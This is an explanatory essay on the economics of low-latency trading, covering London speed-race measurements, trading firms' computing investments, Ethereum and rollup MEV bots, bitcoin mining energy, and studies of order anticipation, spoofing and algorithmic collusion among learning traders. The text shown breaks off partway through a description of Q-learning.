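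Inside the building, firms have moved simple trading rules from software onto specialised chips. Such a chip can have the rule built into its circuits, so it doesn't need to work through a list of instructions as a general-purpose processor does, and it can begin responding while a message is still arriving. In London in 2015, the fastest traders needed about 29 microseconds to react to news from the exchange. *Transmission of market orders through communication line with relativistic delay* (2020) puts the reaction time of electronics in the nanosecond range, or billionths of a second. The same paper gives light-speed delays from New York of 3.8 milliseconds to Chicago, 18.7 to London and 36.2 to Tokyo. Almost all the remaining delay between cities is therefore travel time, which faster chips cannot reduce.

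Long ocean routes leave more room for improvement. Light would need about 28 milliseconds to travel from New York to London through a straight glass cable, over nine more than in a vacuum. Shortwave radio can cross an ocean, unlike microwave links between towers, because it reflects off the upper atmosphere, but it carries little data and depends on atmospheric conditions. Aquilina and colleagues cite a 2021 press report of dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. Hollow-core fibre guides light through air instead of glass, so its signals travel nearly as fast as radio, and it can carry far more data. These technologies avoid detours or the slowing effect of glass, but none can beat the time light needs in a vacuum.

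Once signals travel at nearly the speed of light, a firm can still save time by choosing where to put its computer. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, calculated where it should go between two distant exchanges. Suppose a company's shares trade in both New York and London, and the two prices briefly differ. A computer in New York receives the London price 18.7 milliseconds late, and its order takes another 18.7 milliseconds to reach London. By then the difference may have disappeared. A computer between the two cities is less than 18.7 milliseconds from each exchange.

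In the simplest case, where the two prices briefly move apart by similar amounts in opposite directions, the best location is

t = T × b / (a + b).

Here, T is the light-speed delay between the exchanges, t is the delay from the first exchange to the computer, and a and b are the speeds at which prices on the first and second exchanges return to normal. If both return equally fast, the computer belongs halfway between the exchanges. If New York prices return twice as fast as London's, it belongs a third of the way across, 6.2 milliseconds from New York. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped these locations for every pair of 52 exchanges, using how often shares change hands as a stand-in for how fast prices return to normal. Many of the points were at sea, and Science News' *Trading places* imagined traders on a barge off southern Chile.

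Wissner-Gross and Freer accepted that two computers, one at each exchange, could follow an agreed plan and imitate anything a computer in the middle does. But neither exchange could be sure in time that the other half of the trade had happened, so both might demand more capital to cover a possible loss. An auditor beside the middle computer could certify at once that it had sent both orders. The case for building on a barge therefore depends on capital rules as well as physics.

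If many firms put computers in such places and traded with one another there, the computers would form a chain of new markets. In the model, slow price changes travel along the chain much more slowly than light, and fast ones die out before reaching the next market because local traders have already profited from them. Trading between distant exchanges would therefore earn less as the network grew. The calculation is theoretical, and Wissner-Gross and Freer did not observe such a chain.

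### Counting races in London

Ordinary exchange records cannot show how often firms race, because they leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. Suppose three firms try to buy shares at an out-of-date price while the market maker tries to cancel the offer. One firm gets the shares, and the exchange tells the other two that their orders have expired and the market maker that it was too late to cancel. The order book records only the purchase. Aquilina and colleagues instead used the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange and the exchange's replies, including notices of failure. Their data contain about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index.

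They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one of them tried to trade, and the others tried either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

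For the last condition, they set a window equal to the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus the 29 microseconds the fastest firm needed to react to that answer. They capped the window at 500 microseconds. A message that arrived within it must have been sent in response to something else, such as a price change on another exchange.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than two pairs a day would fall within a typical window of 200 microseconds, so coincidence cannot explain that many races. The winner's lead was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost, because small random delays inside the exchange let another overtake it. A share's races lasted a total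 of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. Other firms rarely came close to winning. The six took about 80% of the shares traded in races but provided only 42% through their own standing offers. The four most aggressive took five times as many shares as they provided.

Much of the sniping therefore hit slower traders, although in the basic model of Budish and colleagues fast firms provide all the standing offers. Aquilina and colleagues showed that slow market makers can survive in an extended version. In the earlier example, a slow market maker would collect $2,000 an hour from investors and lose all of it to snipers, but would still break even because it had spent nothing on speed.

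### From two pounds to five billion dollars

The average race in a FTSE 100 share earned only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest possible price change), or roughly £2. Aquilina and colleagues measured this profit by comparing the price in the race with the middle of the market ten seconds later. By that measure, 29% of all races lost money, so the signals that start races are less reliable than the model's perfectly known jumps in value.

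The races together were worth about £132,000 a day. That is 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. On the second measure, investors and others pay about £53,400 for every £1 billion they trade. Traders outside races paid on average just over 3 basis points relative to the middle of the market. Dividing 0.53 by that cost suggests trading would become 17% cheaper if these races disappeared. This estimate assumes that market makers would pass their whole saving on to investors through better prices.

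The estimates depend more on how a race is defined than on statistical error. When Aquilina and colleagues used a 50-microsecond window, the cost fell to 0.20 basis points of all trading and the possible saving to 7%. With a three-millisecond window, which includes races between less advanced firms, the estimates rose to 0.74 basis points and 42%. The longer window is also more likely to include traders who were reacting to one another.

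Aquilina and colleagues estimated a worldwide figure by applying London's 0.42 basis points to all shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2018. They got $4.8 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion across their definitions of a race. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, they estimated $7.0 billion, with a range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion. In the London data, daily race profits closely followed the amount traded, which gives some support for scaling by volume within one market.

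It is much less certain that other countries have the same races as London. US shares each trade on many exchanges, which creates more price gaps to race over, and the calculation does not account for this. Some exchanges' figures include opening and closing auctions, which don't have such races. The data also leave out private electronic markets, where races can occur, and the estimate excludes futures, currencies and government bonds. The $5 billion is a reasonable guide to the scale of racing in shares but could be far off for any one country. Aldridge, in a survey dated September 2026, still used this study as the direct measurement of the race.

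The figure is the money firms race for, before equipment costs. If a few firms have a lasting advantage, they keep part of that money as profit instead of spending it all on speed, so less is wasted even though investors pay the same.

### Has speed made trading cheaper?

Speed races can impose costs even as trading becomes cheaper overall. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic price quoting in 2003. Different shares got it at different times, which allowed the researchers to separate its effect from other changes in the market. Algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies.

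According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the new cable and the microwave towers. The fall is therefore only weak evidence about the later race.

Bad weather provides a more direct test, because heavy rain disrupts microwave signals but not buried cables. A storm between Chicago and New Jersey can temporarily remove the fastest traders' advantage, and it has no obvious connection to what the shares are worth. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) used these interruptions as a natural experiment. During them, market makers lost less to better-informed traders, and trading became cheaper. The speed advantage of a few firms was therefore costing other traders money. But the storms removed a speed difference between traders without slowing the whole market, so the result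 does not imply that slower trading is always cheaper.

Evidence from Taiwan points to a benefit from faster markets. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used to match orders in frequent auctions, at intervals it had cut to five seconds by 2014, and it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge cites a 2026 study that found shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders gained more from the change, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. The study compares continuous trading with auctions seconds apart, so it doesn't settle whether markets need microsecond speeds.

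### Profits, physics and prediction

As the race intensified, high-frequency trading revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012, according to one market analyst's estimate cited by Laughlin and colleagues. This was partly because Americans went from trading about 10 billion shares a day to 5 billion or less. Revenue fell further than volume, so firms also earned roughly half as much per share traded, which fits the analyst's explanation that competition had increased.

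These revenue figures are uncertain, and other estimates for 2009 went as high as $25 billion. The method used by Aquilina and colleagues puts the value of races on the three largest US exchange groups at about $2.7 billion in 2018, more than the analyst's figure for the whole industry's revenue in 2012. Share prices rose a great deal between those years, but the comparison suggests that either the analyst's figure was too low or the worldwide estimate is too high. Revenue also varies widely between firms. In Swedish data cited by Aquilina and colleagues, faster high-frequency traders earned significantly more than slower ones.

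*Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) places the end of the race at the point where another dollar spent on technology earns no extra return. The Chicago route appeared to be close to that point. In 2013, Laughlin and colleagues expected that once a link came within 0.1 milliseconds of the light-speed minimum, further gains could become prohibitively expensive, and reliability and the short connections at each end would matter more.

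But 0.1 milliseconds is 100 microseconds, and the most common winning lead in London was 5 to 10 microseconds, so a gain too small to show up in the total travel time can still decide who wins. The evidence suggests that a firm must keep up with its fastest rivals to win these races, but not that every firm must join them, since slower market makers still provided most of the shares traded in the London races. Firms also can't keep cutting the travel time between cities as they did from 2010 to 2012. They removed about three milliseconds from the trip in those years, and only a fraction of a millisecond is left to remove.

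A firm can still act before news arrives by predicting it. Laughlin and colleagues found that, from late 2011, there was statistically significant trading in New Jersey less than 3.93 milliseconds after price changes in Chicago, too soon for any signal to have made the trip. Some programs may have been predicting the changes from the balance of offers to buy and sell futures. Or firms may have sent orders to both places at prearranged times. The data don't show whether firms were predicting or coordinating, but neither requires a faster link.

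## Does the contest consume ever more computing power and energy?

The data-centre company CoreWeave (2026) announced in April that the trading firm Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its computers. That is roughly twelve times what Laughlin and colleagues expected all the new links between Chicago and New Jersey to cost over five years. Trading firms spend far more on computing than they once spent on cables and towers, but they disclose too little to show whether each firm is buying more because its rivals are.

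The contest is easier to observe on blockchains, where the ledgers are public and anyone can count the trading bots' attempts, their fees and much of what they win.

### What trading firms have bought

Jane Street's agreement covers several data centres and includes Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the next generation when the firm signed. The firm also bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. According to The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026), CoreWeave also has contracts worth $35 billion with Meta and $12 billion with OpenAI. Jane Street's $6 billion commitment is half the size of OpenAI's and about a sixth of Meta's, though this comparison covers only their contracts with CoreWeave.

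The Next Web puts Jane Street's net trading revenue at $20.5 billion a year, probably for 2024. The whole commitment is about 29% of that. CoreWeave's announcement doesn't give the contract's length, but over five years the cost would be $1.2 billion a year, or about 6% of revenue.

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, owns its computers. In early 2025, it reported a research cluster with over 25,000 GPUs, the processors that most AI developers use for training, and 650 petabytes (650 million gigabytes) of storage. It had just over 250 employees, or about one for every 100 GPUs, and traded over $250 billion a day.

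XTX Markets is also building data centres in Kajaani, Finland, at a planned cost of over €1 billion. Markets Media's *XTX Markets to Invest Over €1bn in Data Centre in Finland* (2025) reports that the first will have 22.5 megawatts of power for computers. At full load, that would come to about 200 gigawatt-hours a year. XTX signed a contract for a second building in August 2025, according to Castrén & Snellman's *YIT Data centre construction agreements with XTX Markets* (2025). Data Center Dynamics' *XTX Markets to build data center campus in Kajaani, Finland* mentions reports that the site could eventually reach 250 megawatts.

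That expansion is not certain. A-Team Insight's *XTX Markets Commissions YIT for Second Kajaani Data Centre Build* reports that proposed changes to Finland's electricity tax made the firm doubt its longer-term plans. This suggests that the firm does not have to keep expanding whatever the cost.

### What the computers do

Most of this equipment is for research. XTX produces price forecasts for over 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other investments. According to the XTX Markets job advertisement *HPC Infrastructure Support Engineer*, the cluster analyses large data sets to improve the firm's trading algorithms. Jane Street described its work as training large models on "massive volumes of noisy data" and refining them continuously.

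The location in Finland fits this account. Kajaani is over 2,000 kilometres from London, so a signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel between them by fibre-optic cable. That is a thousand times the lead that usually won the London speed races. Computers in Kajaani can train a model, but the programs that use its forecasts in the fastest markets have to run next to the exchange.

The contest over forecasts is therefore partly separate from the contest over speed, and more money is at stake in it. Speed races in shares are worth $5 billion a year. Jane Street alone takes in about four times that, so the amount at stake in those races does not limit what it can sensibly spend on computing.

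Outsiders can't tell how many processors Jane Street will get, how much electricity they will use, or how much another thousand would improve its forecasts. They also can't tell why a firm buys more processors. It may be afraid of falling behind a rival, or better chips may have made more forecasts worth producing. The published descriptions come from companies with something to sell or jobs to fill. In the announcement of the sale, for example, CoreWeave's head of revenue compared Jane Street to a "frontier lab", meaning a leading AI developer.

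### A bidding war between two bots

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep copies of. Transactions take effect in batches called blocks, and whoever produces the next block decides which transactions go in and in what order. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a transaction can run a small program, and some of these programs work as exchanges. Traders can profit from being first in a block, as they can from being first at a stock exchange. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter the next block and in what order.

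In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded how bots competed for this profit. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and each sender offers a price per unit, usually quoted in gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency). In 2018, miners produced the blocks and normally put the highest-paying transactions first. Waiting transactions were public, so a bot could see a rival's offer and resubmit its own transaction at a higher price. Daian and colleagues called this a priority gas auction.

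One such auction took place on 15 November 2018, after someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably by mistake. Anyone who bought the token at the normal price and sold it to this person would gain 0.79 ether, or $267. Two bots detected the offer and sent 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds. The table shows some of these bids.

| Seconds after first bid | Bot | Bid (gwei per unit of gas) | Result |
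|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | A | 25.10 | Replaced |
| 1.593 | B | 25.00 | Replaced |
| 1.624 | B | 28.75 | Replaced |
| 1.679 | A | 28.81 | Replaced |
| 4.949 | A | 134.02 | Wins the trade |
| 5.599 | B | 133.76 | Fails, but still pays |
| 13.416 | A | 7,716.48 | Too late |
| 13.759 | B | 8,856.24 | Too late |

Bot A's winning transaction used 113,265 units of gas, so its fee was

113,265 × 134.02 gwei = 0.0152 ether, or $5.13.

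That left a profit of about $262. Bot B's transaction entered the same block but stopped because the offer was gone. It used 33,547 units of gas, which cost about $1.52. The two bots together spent 2.5% of the prize.

The bots might easily have spent much more. Given the gas it used, bot A would have broken even at a bid of about 6,960 gwei, and both bots' last bids were higher than that. Those bids cost nothing because they came too late for the block. If the miner had accepted bids for another nine seconds, the winner could have lost money on the trade.

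Daian and colleagues found that winners usually kept most of their revenue as profit. Across 138,948 trades, the median profit was 65% of revenue, although many had only one bidder and the calculation excludes the cost of failed attempts. Profits in contested auctions were often close to zero, but on average the winners still kept more than half of their revenue.

A higher bid moves more money from the bot to the miner, who runs the same program either way, so it doesn't use more computing power. The bots also came to use less gas per trade, because a bot that needs less gas can offer a higher price per unit for the same total fee. In principle, bids in such an auction can rise to the full value of the prize without using more of the network's capacity, whereas firms racing to build cables spend the money on equipment.

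### From public bids to private ones

Ethereum's bots now make most of their bids in private. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) describes the chain of payments. Bot operators, known as searchers, pay builders, specialised firms that assemble whole blocks, to include their transactions. The builders then bid to have their block published, and pay the "proposer", a participant the network picks at random for each block.

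Private bidding keeps most failed transactions off the ledger, because a searcher can submit a transaction on the condition that the builder drops it if it would fail. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) studied transactions from September 2023 to July 2025 and found that only about 1.2% of the bots' successful trades on Ethereum had passed through the public queue. Of the transactions these bots got onto the ledger, 72% succeeded.

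Traders still pay out much of their arbitrage revenue in the private auctions. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied arbitrage between Ethereum's on-chain exchanges and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*. They estimated that 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $32 a trade. Searchers who dealt with many builders kept higher margins, while those tied to a single builder passed on most of the money, and some of them paid out more than they made.

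A searcher's loss can make sense when the builder it pays also owns it. The payments help the builder win blocks, and the builder also earns money from other users in those blocks. Together, the two can make a profit even though the searcher loses money.

Competition has also left fewer firms in the market. Wu and colleagues counted 23 major searchers before October 2024 and 11 in early 2025, when three of them had 90% of the volume. Daily trades grew about sevenfold over the study period.

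### Why cheap capacity fills with failed attempts

Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are "rollups", networks that process transactions themselves and periodically record the results on Ethereum. They are faster and much cheaper than Ethereum, but they have no public queue of pending transactions, so a bot can't see a trade that is about to open a price gap. By the time the block appears, another bot may have taken the profit. Bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether a gap exists. Each transaction checks prices on many exchanges when it runs, trades if it finds a gap and otherwise stops.

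*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, a June 2025 post by the research group Flashbots, examines one of these bots on Base. A typical successful trade earned the bot $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees, but it made about 350 failed attempts for each success, so it could profit only if each failure cost less than about 0.03 cents. Including failures, it used about 132 million units of gas per successful trade, while the trade itself could have taken as little as 200,000.

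Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) worked out how many attempts to expect in *Blockspace Under Pressure*. Suppose a price gap worth r opens at a random point in a block that contains S attempts by bots, and the first attempt after the gap opens takes the profit. The gap is equally likely to open before the first attempt, between any two consecutive attempts or after the last one, which makes S + 1 possible positions. Nobody takes the profit if the gap opens after the last attempt, so the chance that some bot succeeds is S/(S + 1), and each attempt earns r/(S + 1) on average.

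If an attempt costs k, bots will keep adding attempts until the expected earnings have fallen to k. This gives

S = r/k − 1.

The next table shows the result for a price gap worth $1, if the block has room for every attempt.

| Cost per attempt | Number of attempts | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 9 | $0.90 |
| 1 cent | 99 | $0.99 |
| 0.1 cents | 999 | $0.999 |

Making attempts a hundred times cheaper increases their number from 9 to 999, but raises the bots' total spending by only ten cents. The prize limits their spending, while the amount of capacity they use depends on what capacity costs. If it were almost free, the number of attempts would have almost no limit.

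Ethereum's Dencun upgrade in March 2024 made the rollups much cheaper to use and tested this prediction. Wang and colleagues found that the gas used by speculative bots on Base grew 184-fold between the upgrade and its peak in June 2025, while other users' gas grew about 11-fold. Base was also expanding its capacity during this time. In their data, a 1% increase in the network's capacity target was associated with a 1.64% increase in the bots' gas. In *First-Spammed, First-Served*, Gogol, Schneider and Tessone (2025) found that bots whose transactions failed had rarely offered more for priority and had usually sent duplicates instead. This pattern became stronger after the upgrade.

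At the peak, bots used much of these networks' capacity. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that speculative bots used over half the gas on Base and Optimism in early 2025 but paid less than a quarter of the fees. Flashbots calculated that bots used almost all of the 11 million units of gas per second that Base added between November 2024 and February 2025. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* gives a lower share for 2025 as a whole, about a quarter on major rollups.

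Pahari and colleagues counted transactions instead of gas. Transactions that could disappear from the ledger without changing anything except the fees paid made up 37% of the total on Base and 24% on Optimism, against 2.6% on Ethereum. Not all of these came from trading bots. Some were ordinary trades that failed because the price had moved, and others were part of phishing schemes. But the bots the researchers identified on Base made 716 million such attempts and 14 million successful trades, a success rate of 2%.

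Those failures used up most of the profit. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the bots on Base made money after fees on their successful trades, but only 28% did after fees on failed attempts were included. Bots that searched for arbitrage entirely by speculation made more than eight million successful trades and lost 28 ether as a group, which means they spent almost exactly what they won, as the model predicts.

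Other bots did better. Those that calculated at least some of their trades in advance, then checked on the network whether each was still profitable, made about 1,400 ether from arbitrage on Base after all fees. The model assumes that every attempt has the same chance, so it leaves out such differences. The classification is also imperfect, because a bot that disguised its calculations would appear to be only guessing.

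Fees don't cover the full cost of failed attempts. Every computer that checks the network has to run them, and anyone who keeps the full history has to store them. Base's history takes up 9 terabytes even though the network opened in 2023, compared with 3.5 terabytes for Ethereum's, which goes back to 2015. Wang and colleagues report that several companies that make blockchain data searchable announced they would end free access to Base data because of the expense. The bots imposed these costs on outsiders even though their own spending stayed close to the prize.

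### Charging more, or selling priority

Flashbots argued that MEV had become the main limit on how far blockchains could grow, since bots would fill whatever capacity engineers added. It proposed an auction in which bots could see enough of the waiting transactions to bid for the place right behind one. Flashbots was developing this kind of auction, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its measurements agree fairly well with those of academic researchers.

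Base tried simpler measures. In June 2025, it cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million units of gas, and over the next 30 days the bots' use fell by 34% and other users' by 24%. In December, it introduced a minimum gas price, which it then raised in steps from 0.0002 to 0.005 gwei. The bots' share of gas fell from 27% to about 10% by the end of February 2026 and was mostly below 10% from March to June.

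The fall wasn't steady. The bots' use rose after two of the increases, possibly because volatile prices had created more gaps to exploit. But in the weeks after the minimum first took effect, the bots used 40% less gas while other users used 9% more. A fee that an ordinary user would hardly notice can make hundreds of failed attempts unprofitable.

Wang and colleagues also disagree that bots will absorb all future growth. In their model, the bots' share of gas levels off if the value of price gaps grows in proportion to ordinary use. They found roughly this relation on Base. On Arbitrum, the bots' opportunities grew faster than trading, so a stable share is less certain there.

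Arbitrum used to process transactions in order of arrival, which gave bots a reason to race for speed. In April 2025, it introduced Timeboost, which auctions the use of an express lane for one minute at a time. Everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025, since updated with data to April 2026) examined 494,608 of these auctions. The auctions raised about $7.1 million, or about $14 a minute, for the organisation that governs Arbitrum. Three bidders won 99.74% of them: the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, a service that resells access to the lane.

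Selling priority did little to prevent failures, as 13.83% of Arbitrum's transactions failed before Timeboost and 12.61% failed afterwards. In the express lane, 30% failed. Messias and Torres re-ran six transactions that Kairos had sent in one block, four of which had failed. When they ran each one alone at the start of the block, all six succeeded. Kairos had apparently checked the transactions separately, although the first two changed the conditions that the others depended on.

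The auction also became less competitive. Early in 2026, Wintermute and Selini began buying access per transaction from Kairos instead of paying for a full minute. With fewer serious bidders, the average price of a minute fell from between $10 and $30 to under $6. There is no sign that the value of priority to the bidders fell as much, and spending can stay well below its ceiling when a contest has few rivals.

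### Bitcoin and the price of electricity

Bitcoin miners compete by using electricity to run computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. The first to find a solution adds the next block and collects new bitcoins plus fees. The network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty about every two weeks so that miners find a solution roughly every ten minutes, however many computers take part. More efficient chips therefore increase the number of guesses without increasing the number of blocks.

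The value of the reward determines how much electricity miners can afford. Since April 2024, a block has paid 3.125 new bitcoins, and miners produce about 144 blocks a day. Suppose a bitcoin costs $100,000, miners spend half their income on electricity, and a kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents. Leaving out fees, the daily reward is

3.125 × 144 × $100,000 = $45 million.

Half of that buys 450 million kilowatt-hours a day, a constant load of nearly 19 gigawatts. This is over 800 times the power of XTX's first data centre in Kajaani. If the price of a bitcoin doubled, miners could afford twice as much electricity. The mining reward halves about every four years, and miners with high costs then have to switch off unless the price or fees make up for it.

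So far, bitcoin mining's demand for energy is open-ended only because the price of bitcoin has no fixed upper limit. Using more electricity doesn't make the reward larger. A network can also change the contest, as Ethereum did in 2022 when it replaced mining with a system that chooses block producers at random from people who have put up ether as a deposit. The change ended nearly all of Ethereum's electricity use.

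### Has spending outgrown the prize?

On blockchains, spending has tracked the amount that could be won. Speculative bots on Base spent nearly everything they won, but bidders for Arbitrum's express lane spent less as competition weakened. Bots' use of capacity, however, grew much faster than ordinary use because each attempt had become so cheap, and it fell when Base charged more.

Trading firms' computing budgets have grown too, but so has the revenue that pays for them. Jane Street alone now earns nearly three times the $7.2 billion estimated for the whole high-frequency trading industry in 2009, though the comparison is loose because Jane Street does much more than high-frequency trading. If the firm's agreement with CoreWeave lasts several years, it would use only a small part of annual revenue, so there is no sign yet that spending on computers has outgrown what the firm can earn from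 trading.

Trading firms may also use their computers for other purposes. The founder of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with machine-learned models, later founded the AI developer DeepSeek. If other firms do the same, their computing could grow faster than their trading revenue without any escalation in trading.

The prize also limits spending more strictly than it limits computing. If the same work costs half as much next year, a firm can do twice as much of it on the same budget, as the bots did when fees fell. Total computation in trading could therefore keep growing as long as chips improve. For spending to run away too, the extra computing would have to find new profits instead of taking them from rivals.

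## Do trading systems model their rivals, and does that make them fight harder?

Trading programs already make money by predicting one another. Some trade ahead of a rival's large order, and others use spoofing to mislead programs that read the order book. Their targets respond by becoming harder to predict, which is some of the escalation that the runaway scenario depends on. But in the most detailed experiments with learning programs, the rivals learned to compete less, at the expense of other investors.

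### Trading against a predictable order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares. Buying them all at once would push the price up sharply, so its program buys 500 every minute. After ten minutes, a rival's program detects the pattern and buys 5,000 shares. The fund's later purchases raise the price by five cents, and the rival sells its shares for a gain of $250. The fund pays more for the rest of its order because the rival bought first. This practice, called algo-sniffing, is a form of order anticipation and is generally legal if the trader uses only public market data, but a broker may not trade ahead of its own client.

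The fund can vary the size and timing of its purchases or spread them over several exchanges. The rival then needs more data and a better statistical model to find the pattern. Both sides have a reason to keep improving, but the money at stake limits what either will spend, as in the speed race.

A trader who is forced to sell is even easier to predict. In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen modelled what happens when others know that a trader must sell, for instance because a lender wants its money back. The others sell too, then buy the shares back after the price has fallen further. Because they are selling when they might normally have bought, the market is least liquid when the distressed trader most needs liquidity. The price falls further than the forced sale alone would have pushed it, then recovers. Traders can also profit by pushing a vulnerable rival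 into distress, and the trouble can spread to other traders and markets.

### When do false orders work?

Spoofing works only on traders who learn from the order book. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Xintong Wang, Wellman and colleagues (2021) simulated a market for one security to find out when spoofing is profitable. Ordinary traders in the simulation use one of two strategies. One ignores the order book and sets prices from the trader's own estimate of value. The other, which can be spoofed, uses recent orders and trades to estimate which prices people will accept.

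The researchers tried many mixes of strategies and looked for those in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy. Without a spoofer, many traders read the order book, which made prices more accurate and trading more beneficial overall. But this also meant that even simple spoofing could distort prices and reduce the traders' combined gains. Fewer traders read the book once a spoofer was active, though some still did in most of the simulated markets because the information remained worth having.

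The group tested two defences. An exchange can hide the orders closest to the best prices, so a spoofer no longer knows where to place a false order without someone accepting it. This also takes information away from honest traders, and it helped the market overall only under some conditions. Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring orders at the prices where spoofers tend to place them. Spoofing partly limits itself, because it becomes less profitable as more traders stop reading the order book. Traders have still tried it in real markets, and US prosecutors charged one trader over spoofing that took place on the day of the 2010 flash crash.

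### Predicting another program's predictions

A program that predicts its rival may face a rival that anticipates that prediction, and so on without end. Whether this leads to escalation depends on the situation.

Suppose two firms both know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. If a firm expects its rival to buy y thousand shares, its most profitable purchase, in thousands, is

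x = (120 − y) / 2.

A firm that expects no competition buys 60,000 shares. A rival that predicts this should buy 30,000. If the first firm predicts that response, it should buy 45,000, and a rival that predicts the 45,000 should buy 37,500. Further rounds give 41,250 and 39,375, and the amounts converge on 40,000 shares for each firm. After a few rounds, another level of prediction gains a firm almost nothing.

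Other situations have no such resting point. Suppose a fund can send its order to either of two equally good exchanges, and a rival can watch only one. The fund wants to avoid the exchange that the rival is watching, so each correct prediction gives the other side a reason to change. The fund's best defence is to choose at random, because then no model of the fund, however elaborate, can predict its choice better than a coin toss. Real programs are rarely perfectly random, so there is usually some pattern to find, but more computing power can't improve the rival's predictions beyond what that pattern allows.

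### Traders that evolve together

Doyne Farmer and Spyros Skouras compared trading strategies to species in an ecosystem. What a strategy earns depends on which other strategies are in the market and how much money is invested in them. A successful strategy attracts imitators and changes the conditions that made it profitable. In nature, mutual adaptation can produce faster predators and prey, but it can also produce stable populations or cycles.

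Simulations have produced several of these patterns. In *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races*, Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021) gave each trader a strategy described by one number between −1 and 1. The strategies range from giving up the whole profit margin to get a deal to improving on the best available price by the smallest possible step. Each trader tries a slightly different number for a while and keeps the new number if profits rise.

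When only one buyer and one seller could adapt, their strategies settled at about −0.75 for the buyer and 0.75 for the seller. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2021) found that when many traders could adapt, their strategies stayed stable for periods of hundreds of thousands of interactions between traders, with occasional periods of change in between, and did not escalate steadily.

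A one-number strategy can't become more sophisticated, so Alexandrov and colleagues also let traders evolve whole programs. Their method combines parts of the more profitable programs, adds random changes and repeats this with the offspring. In one run of 40 generations, 50 evolving buyers and 50 simple ones traded with 100 simple sellers. Profits rose quickly, then steadily declined. The researchers say profits fell because a trader who improves on the best price by two cents loses the deal to one who improves on it by three, who loses to one who improves on it by four, until almost no margin is left.

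This is escalation, but it ends when the margin reaches zero, and it gives traders on the other side of the market better prices. The programs grew longer without becoming more sophisticated. By generation 30, the most profitable one performed ten subtractions in a row, which together subtracted 34 from the best price. The researchers chose this single run as a successful example, so although it shows that such escalation can happen, it doesn't show how often.

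Trading systems that model the market more elaborately don't always win. Cliff cites trials in which two very simple strategies that don't learn outperformed well-known adaptive ones under some conditions.

### A market for learning speculators

The two firms in the earlier example could both earn more by buying less, as the table shows.

| | Shares bought by each firm | Price rise | Profit of each firm |
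|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 | 80 cents | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 | 60 cents | $18,000 |
| One cheats | 45,000 and 30,000 | 75 cents | $20,250 and $13,500 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the decision to buy speed. If both hold back, each earns $2,000 more than under competition, but either could then gain another $2,250 by cheating. But if the firms meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating.

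Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs would find such an arrangement without any way to communicate. Their simulated market has four kinds of participant:

- Speculators know the true value of the asset and decide how much to buy or sell. Learning programs play this role, and there are two of them in the main experiments.
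- Noise traders buy and sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. They might be pension funds hedging a risk or individuals who follow simple price patterns.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the risk of pricing it wrongly.

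In each round, everyone trades a new asset whose true value becomes known at the end, much like an option about to expire. The speculators use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a rating for every possible order in every situation, defined by the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 31 price levels, ten possible true values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries.

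After each trade, the program updates one entry by the rule

new rating = (1 − α) × old rating + α × (profit + ρ × best rating in the next situation).

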